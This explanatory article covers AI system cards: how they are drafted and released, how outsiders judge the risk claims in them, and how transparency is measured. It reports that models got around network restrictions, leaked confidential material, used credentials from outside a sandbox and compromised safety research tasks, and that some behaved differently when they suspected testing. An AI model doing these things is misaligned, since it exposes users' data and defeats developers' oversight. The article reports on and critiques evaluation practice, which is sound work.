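# Disclosure and confidentiality of AI model documentation before release

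## What system cards are and how they come to be published

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes what a system can do, how the developer tested it, what safeguards it has, and why the developer decided to release it or hold it back. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish one with each major model, normally on launch day. Until then the card is a confidential draft, although a fair number of people inside and outside the company already know some of its contents.

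Five other kinds of document sit close to the system card, and their names are easy to confuse. The developer writes all six.

| Document | What it contains | For whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short account of one model's intended uses, test results and limits | Users, and programmers who build on the model | At release, with later updates |
| System card | Capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for the release decision | Users, researchers, officials, the press | At release, or when a developer announces that it is withholding a model |
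| Safety framework | A standing policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires | The developer's own decision-makers and the public | In force continuously, with revisions |
| Risk report | The overall risk from all the developer's models, including unreleased ones | The public | Periodically |
| Transparency report | The disclosures that California's SB 53 requires | The public | When the developer deploys a new frontier model |
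| Model Report | A safety and security report under the EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Before a signatory places the model on the EU market |

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In a system card, the developer assesses a particular model against these thresholds.

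Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, explains that a risk report covers the whole range of models and protections, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that picture. A reader may need both. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' or users' intentions) from very low to low, and refers to the August risk report for the discussion.

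### How the form grew

In a paper that circulated from 2018 and was formally published in 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short, readable sheet on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Researchers at Meta then argued that a sheet on the model alone misses much of the risk, which arises from how the data, model and finished product interact. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card for that reason, and repeats a common comparison of a model by itself to an engine without a car. Meta's 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what appears in a feed or a search.

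OpenAI used the same name for a rather different kind of document. *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier's post on the blog of the software vendor Promptfoo, tentatively traces the first card to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, but notes that Meta's researchers used the term earlier. OpenAI published a card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic then adopted the practice. These cards came to describe capabilities, safety tests and outside evaluations, and most people in the field now use the term in this sense.

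System cards also became long. The Mythos Preview card runs to 245 pages and includes, besides tests for weapons and hacking, an assessment of the model by a clinical psychiatrist. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine pages. The page counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Google DeepMind refers readers to the previous model's card for known limitations and risks, and to a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for details of dangerous capabilities. The title "model card" is also a poor guide to the contents, because the nine pages include results in five areas of severe risk.

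OpenAI issued the card for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, saying that its safety approach had largely stayed the same. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models and is a set of web pages with a PDF version. There is no standard for what a card must look like, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of one will confuse organisations trying to compare products.

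### Public, restricted and secret

Information about an unreleased model can be public, restricted or secret. Public information is open to anyone. Restricted information is shared on agreed terms with a limited group outside the developer, such as an evaluator, a customer or a government office. Secret information has not left the developer, and may have reached only a few teams there.

Most of what ends up in a system card is first secret, then restricted, then public, and parts of the same finding can become public at different times. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), a test by the security firm Irregular showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. One flaw let a malicious app reach private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Those findings are public,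 but the flaws were still going through responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can repair a problem before telling everyone else, so the technical details presumably remained restricted.

### From training to publication

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented because Anthropic described much of the process in its system card. During training, what the company knew about the model was secret in the strict sense. Its researchers saved checkpoints, which are versions of the model frozen partway through training, and used software to review several hundred thousand transcripts of the model at work. They learned, among other things, that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model successfully got around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. Employment contracts and trade-secret law ordinarily keep staff quiet about such findings.

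The next stage was internal deployment, the company's own use of a model it has not released. Early signs of strong capabilities worried Anthropic, so it added a new review before wide internal use. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Research leadership reviewed their recommendation and lifted the restriction, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's own account, the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only as staff used the model under monitoring.

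Once a model is deployed internally, many more people know about it, and the model itself can leak confidential information. An earlier version of Mythos Preview posted an internal user's code-related material on a public web page against that user's wishes. The final version also very occasionally shared confidential information with employees through web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.0002% of monitored outputs and added safeguards afterwards. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

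Companies run capability and safety tests alongside all this, sometimes on a different version from the one they release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological danger on several checkpoints and reported the highest score. Expert red teaming, in which specialists test whether a model will give dangerous help, takes longer, so the specialists used an earlier checkpoint that Anthropic judged comparable based on the automated scores.

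Some of this information passes from secret to restricted when external evaluators become involved. METR (a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously), Epoch AI (a research institute) and government organisations tested Mythos Preview before release. Anthropic also published findings on hacking ability from partners it did not name. OpenAI uses external evaluators too, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. The UK institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

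Contracts largely determine what these evaluators may disclose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), developers typically grant access to non-public information under custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

Early customers also hold restricted information. Anthropic shared earlier versions of Mythos Preview with some pilot users, who reported no serious incidents. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much a customer may reveal. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article and a weak source, reports that selected partners had Claude Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch in November 2026. According to the article, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof on launch day and credited a non-public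 Anthropic model, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Fable 5.2.

Staff draft a system card as results come in. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model affects the latest risk report. According to the personal blog rentierdigital, Anthropic gave a near-final version of one card's alignment section to an instance of Mythos Preview, which also had access to most of the company's internal chat channels, and published the model's review in the card.

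Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. It restricted the release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

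The card came out on 7 April, six weeks after wide internal use began, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The company removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had helped assess the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Such corrections are routine enough that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a change log, and Google DeepMind says it may update its model cards from time to time.

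### What a system card is for

Developers expect a system card to serve four purposes. The oldest is to inform users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company hopes fuller information will help developers build responsible applications, and Anthropic used the Mythos Preview card to urge its partners not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Developers also use the card to justify the release decision and to give outsiders material for checking that decision. Finally, the card helps developers meet legal duties. Anthropic reports tests under both its voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. For regulatory purposes, it counts more than 50 deaths in a single incident, or a billion dollars in damage, as catastrophic.

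Material included in a system card for one purpose can make the card harder to use for another. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and tries to skip them. An ordinary user has even less reason to read them.

A more serious conflict arises when the evidence for a decision is too sensitive to publish in full. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index of model capability was climbing at between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on where one places the break in the trend. The company attributed the gains to human researchers rather than AI and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its most direct evidence was interviews with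 the people who had made the advances. It conceded that this was also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", since the details were research-sensitive, and it gave external reviewers additional detail.

The conclusion was therefore public, but part of the evidence was restricted and the rest was secret. The interviews were Anthropic's strongest justification, but ordinary readers can make almost no use of them. They have to rely on the supporting arguments, such as Anthropic's estimate that a roughly fourfold gain in self-reported staff productivity still yields less than a doubling of research progress.

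## How outsiders judge risk from a system card

Most people who read a system card cannot run the developer's tests, look at its logs or interview its staff, so they have to judge the release from the argument in the card. That argument starts with a threat, such as someone using the model to make a biological weapon, followed by a test, a score, a capability threshold, the safeguards and the release decision. If one step is missing, precision in the others does not help much. For example, a score of 3 out of 10 means little to a reader who does not know what score would have worried the developer.

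### From a threat to a release decision

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that readers can use as a checklist. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation (efforts to get the model's best performance), the model's results, a human baseline, and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers' reports often lack the information that third parties need to vouch for a test's quality. The standard does not cover safeguards or release decisions, so the last three rows of this table go beyond it.

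| Step | What the reader needs to know | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what with the model, and which part is hard for them today | The test measures a skill that attackers already have |
| Test | The kind and number of tasks, an example, and how graders marked the answers | The model passes by recalling textbook facts |
| Elicitation | The exact checkpoint, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and whether safeguards were off | A half-hearted attempt produces a reassuring score |
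| Score | The number of runs, the spread of results, and how people do on the same tasks | Luck looks like a trend |
| Capability threshold | The result that would count as crossing it, fixed before the test | The developer moves the line |
| Safeguard | What it blocks, what it misses, and how hard testers tried to get round it | A filter that stops only careless users looks strong |
| Remaining risk | Which harms are still possible, how likely they are, and through which users | "Low" means something different to each reader |
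| Release decision | The grounds for it, and what would reverse it | The reader mistakes a commercial choice for a safety finding |

Developers already share many details of their ChemBio evaluations privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard and argues that publishing more of these details would let a wider range of experts improve the evaluation methods.

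Anthropic's biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, show how much outsiders can learn about risk from a system card. The results relate to the CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. According to passages the blogger thezvi quotes from the card, participants used the model on one of two tasks, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

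A reader can follow this as far as the score, with some reservations. A comparison group working without the model would be better evidence than the participants' statements, which are opinions. The teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. People with more time to fix those problems might do better.

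The next step is much harder to follow because the reader does not know what result would have crossed the threshold. The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and Anthropic still placed the newer model below CB-2. The reader cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed that. The blogger agrees with the decision but asks for this information, and doubts that the method would give warning before a model became dangerous.

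The safeguards matter because Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is broadly available and blocks most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable's biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version and its cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, since a better filter blocks fewer harmless requests, but a looser filter would also block less. Readers need the share of harmful requests that got past each version to tell which explanation is right.

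After a block, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, so a reader judging the remaining risk also has to consider what those models would reveal. For Mythos 5.2, the risk depends a lot on how well the company vets applicants.

Even when tests clearly show whether a model crosses a threshold, the result does not determine whether the company will release it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and a company could also release a model for reasons that have little to do with the tests.

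Developers often shorten the risk argument by comparing a new model with an old one. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. It concluded that Opus 5 also posed very low alignment risk. This approach is efficient and easy to follow, but it only works if the older assessment was right, and it can become less convincing with repeated use. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic accepted that greater capabilities had weakened some of its supporting claims, but said it still had more than enough support for its conclusions. thezvi thinks frequent releases make such updates unavoidable, but fears that developers could keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

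### What a small number of runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each are too few to conclude that the newer version is twice as good.

If each version has an underlying success rate (the share of attacks it would complete over a very large number of runs), a 95% interval gives the rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) excludes rates so low that three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that three or fewer would be equally rare. That leaves an interval from about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

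These intervals overlap a good deal, but two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both versions were equally good and nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60, so the newer checkpoint may be much better, slightly better or somewhat worse. The institute would need about 40 to 50 runs of each version to distinguish a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60% with reasonable reliability.

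The results are much more informative about whether the model can complete such an attack at all. Three successes matter a great deal for a threshold based on that ability. Even if the first version's true success rate were only 7%, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. However, the interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, not for differences between the simulation and a real network with people defending it.

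Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures. That rate is about 26% after 10 failures and about 3% after 100. A developer that reports no successes in ten attempts has not ruled out that the model succeeds one time in five.

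Even 100 test runs will probably miss rare behaviour. Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes. At that rate, 100 runs would have about a 1% chance of catching the behaviour, and a developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

Large samples allow finer comparisons. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The confidence interval around 3.1% is about 2% to 4%, so chance could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be luck.

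Even with a narrow interval, the reader learns only how the model behaves in the test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not solve that problem.

Readers also need to know which checkpoint was tested. If the UK institute had given both versions of the attacking model the same name, a reader might have combined their runs into 9 successes out of 20, a 45% rate that is accurate for neither version. A failure by an early checkpoint is even weaker evidence about a later one, which may have had weeks of further training.

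The same model can score differently depending on how testers elicit its abilities. A model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time, so two system cards could report 30% and 83% for the same ability. Tools, time limits and safeguards also affect the score. A reader who does not know these conditions cannot compare two developers' results or tell whether a determined attacker would do better.

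Tests become less informative as models improve, because a model that solves nearly every task leaves no room to measure further improvement. In *Section 2*, hugobowne's digest of the Mythos Preview card notes that most of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's capability index were already too easy for that model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

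Outsiders then have to extrapolate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon from the rise in its index score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The paper starts from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, estimates 2.86 doublings, and arrives at 87 hours. The arithmetic is right, but an error of half a doubling either way would give about 62 or 123 hours. The estimate also assumes that the relationship between index score and time horizon still holds for much longer tasks.

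### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it doubles the pace of progress or could replace the company's researchers. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic said it did not believe internal use of the model had doubled its overall rate of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. thezvi accused the company of gaslighting its readers.

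METR had unusually good evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

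Anthropic and METR had almost the same estimate of how fast the scores were rising. According to thezvi's review of the card, Anthropic's figure was 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and the ratio reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits. Both estimates use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic and METR could still reach different conclusions because they were answering slightly different questions.

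One difference is that METR assessed the company's progress up to October, including models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, according to thezvi, while METR's headline estimate extends to Model 4.

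METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but it had an early form of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain. This supports Anthropic's position on whether the model could replace researchers, but leaves open whether it doubles their progress.

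New data can also change the estimate. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR arrived at a higher figure, 1.9, because it added the newer, unreleased models. Most of the gap came from the choice of models, though a reader who saw the two figures in separate documents might suspect a disagreement about method.

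The more difficult difference is in how acceleration is defined. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. Measuring what AI contributes requires comparing the current pace with what it would be without AI. Anthropic used this second comparison in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. A claim about Mythos 5.2 alone is narrower still, because earlier models already help with the research.

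METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that number very uncertain. If it is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4. AI's contribution could also be larger than these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that research tends to run into diminishing returns, so without AI the company might by now have fallen below its earlier pace.

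In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

A model of researcher productivity that METR (2026) published in July helps explain the gap. Anthropic's contributors were producing on average eight times as much code as before, but coding is only part of their work. Under a standard economic assumption about how easily people can substitute coding for other work (the Cobb–Douglas case), a researcher's overall productivity is multiplied by 8 to the power β, where β is the share of working time originally spent coding. A researcher who spent a third of their time coding becomes twice as productive, and one who spent half becomes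 about 2.8 times as productive. These results hardly change if the assumption is slightly wrong, because 8 is close to e². Research may speed up by less, since researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

The benchmark estimate has weaknesses too. Bot Mutiny reports that it varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the figure fell because Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving fastest, but METR thought it had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

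thezvi is right that Anthropic could not confidently exclude a doubling when its own interval ran to 2.28. It does not follow that the doubling had already happened. On the card's figures a ratio below 2 was somewhat more likely, and the part due to AI would be smaller. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence differently, and thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic partly settled the matter the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, when it updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. thezvi quotes a passage in which the company says it has met the threshold, because its policy applies when it can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. In the same filing, the company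 says AI has already been speeding up its research.

The card and the S-1 are compatible if one reads the card as a statement about a single model and the S-1 as a statement about the company, but few readers would have drawn that distinction from the card. A new model's contribution to research appears only in the scores of later models, and this delay also matters for safety. Anthropic had pointed out the delay in April, when it argued that Mythos Preview could not have caused its own jump in scores. By November, the same delay was a reason for concern about future models.

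Outsiders cannot go much further with the published evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

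### What outsiders could not reproduce

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed an earlier card in the same series, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the documentation and did not test the models. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

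To reproduce some results, outsiders would have needed Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Other results required very large computing budgets or settings unavailable through the public API. Around the time of the review, outsiders could not run the models at all, because a US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using them and Anthropic shut them down for everyone to comply.

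A result that outsiders cannot reproduce may still be correct, but readers should give it less weight, especially if it is a headline result. Simula found similar practices at other leading developers. It considered Anthropic better than OpenAI and Google at comparing models and at disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination.

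The reviewers were more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The card included the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic reported all this, but Simula thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

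Readers need the underlying rates to interpret a sevenfold increase, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and these would justify very different decisions. Simula's complaint about tone is harder to test than its complaint about reproducibility, though someone who read only the summary could easily have missed the change.

Simula also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. This is a problem for honest users and for anyone checking the card. An outsider who repeats a test and gets a lower score cannot tell whether the cause is an exaggerated claim, a weaker setup or the hidden safeguard.

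Anthropic appears to have changed this measure soon after publication. It published the card on 9 June 2026, and the card's changelog for 11 June mentions an initial version of safeguards against using the model to develop advanced language models. The revised card instead describes the replacement, which passes the request to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote on the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard and updated the passage on welfare concerns. A copy of the card downloaded on 9 June would therefore have contained an out-of-date description of the product by 11 June.

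### Is a system card advertising?

The developer chooses the tests, writes the summary and publishes the system card on the day it releases the model. In November 2026 Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had an interest in appearing both highly capable and in control of the risks.

Accurate descriptions of the same result can leave readers with different impressions. On a test of 1,829 previously published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. This is a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 10%, or a 44% reduction in the number of flaws missed. Anthropic also cited a security firm's report that every other frontier model the firm had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, but readers can do very little to check this claim because the firm is unnamed.

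METR's reviews strengthen the objection. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In November, METR reviewed the August report, comparing the public version with a private one and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR reviewed risk reports, not system cards, but Anthropic's cards rely on those reports for the wider assessment.

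Defenders of system cards reply that a published claim commits the developer to something others can check. The dispute over Mythos 5.2 partly supports them. thezvi could challenge Anthropic's conclusion because the card included an interval and the results of the refits. Anthropic had also reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, so readers could see the estimate approach the threshold over several weeks. A developer free to treat its cards purely as advertising would probably have left out those figures and the UK institute's finding about safety research.

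A developer commits to very little by publishing a vague claim. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers, and it is hard to say what observation would prove this wrong. The claim about doubling the pace of research was much easier to dispute because it contained a number.

Readers of a system card need to know where its numbers came from. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that this figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research, and that a true fourfold gain would be a radical development. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering, and to say so if the company did not take the survey very seriously.

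## How complete and how timely the published documents are

Hundreds of pages of documentation can still leave readers unable to judge a model. "Transparency" covers three properties that are better considered separately. A document is complete if it contains the information a reader needs for a particular decision, timely if the reader has it when making that decision, and checkable if someone other than the developer can confirm it. All three depend on the reader. A programmer choosing a model for a product needs test results and known limits on the day the model goes on sale, while an official worried about biological weapons needs other facts, and probably needs them sooner.

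Many published documents are complete or timely, but not both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a serious safeguard failure long after it began. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of this gap about four months after it ended. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier either, and it retrospectively raised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings, though no higher than "low". Its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off for those chats, was up to date but incomplete in a way its writers did not know about.

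*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that IBM was the only one of 13 companies to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. IBM's Granite model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven kinds of harm, including violence, deception and leaks of personal data. These results are easy to check, but they are of little use for judging whether the model could help a hacker break into a hospital's computer systems.

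Redactions can also leave the public unable to check claims that reviewers with the full text can check. For example, Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because it could help people misuse models or was commercially sensitive. The company showed everything it had removed to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

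### What the transparency scores count

The best-known measure of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey that began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

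The average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency appears to have improved sharply and then fallen almost as much.

Much of that swing comes from changes in the survey. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. The companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI entering for the first time. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the Index, which let them add facts they had never published. In 2025, only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as much on average, partly because the researchers could not find information that only the company had, and perhaps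 also because companies that decline to take part tend to be more secretive.

Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got a lower score in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found several cases where companies disclosed less on indicators that had not changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and its o3 system card had much less about how the company enforces its usage rules than its GPT-4 card did. Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. The evidence supports a decline at some of the largest companies but is not enough to measure its size.

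The Index's individual indicators are more useful here than its totals. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of capability, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of risk. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results can expose a company to lawsuits. Even fewer companies published the code and prompts that would let others check their results. Two did so for capability tests, one for risk tests, and none for tests of safeguards.

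In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They rated each card's coverage of 11 categories as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often superficially, and over 80% omitted interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. A missing safety section matters less for a small, specialised model than for a frontier one, so these percentages probably overstate the danger. The cards were also hard to compare. Across all the documents they studied, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

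A separate exercise scored 50 models automatically. Software searched the web for documentation on each topic, and three language models rated what it found, with the majority deciding the score. Safety evaluation and critical risks account for 45 of the scheme's 100 points. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety are each worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. Because of missing information, the models lost 148 points (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

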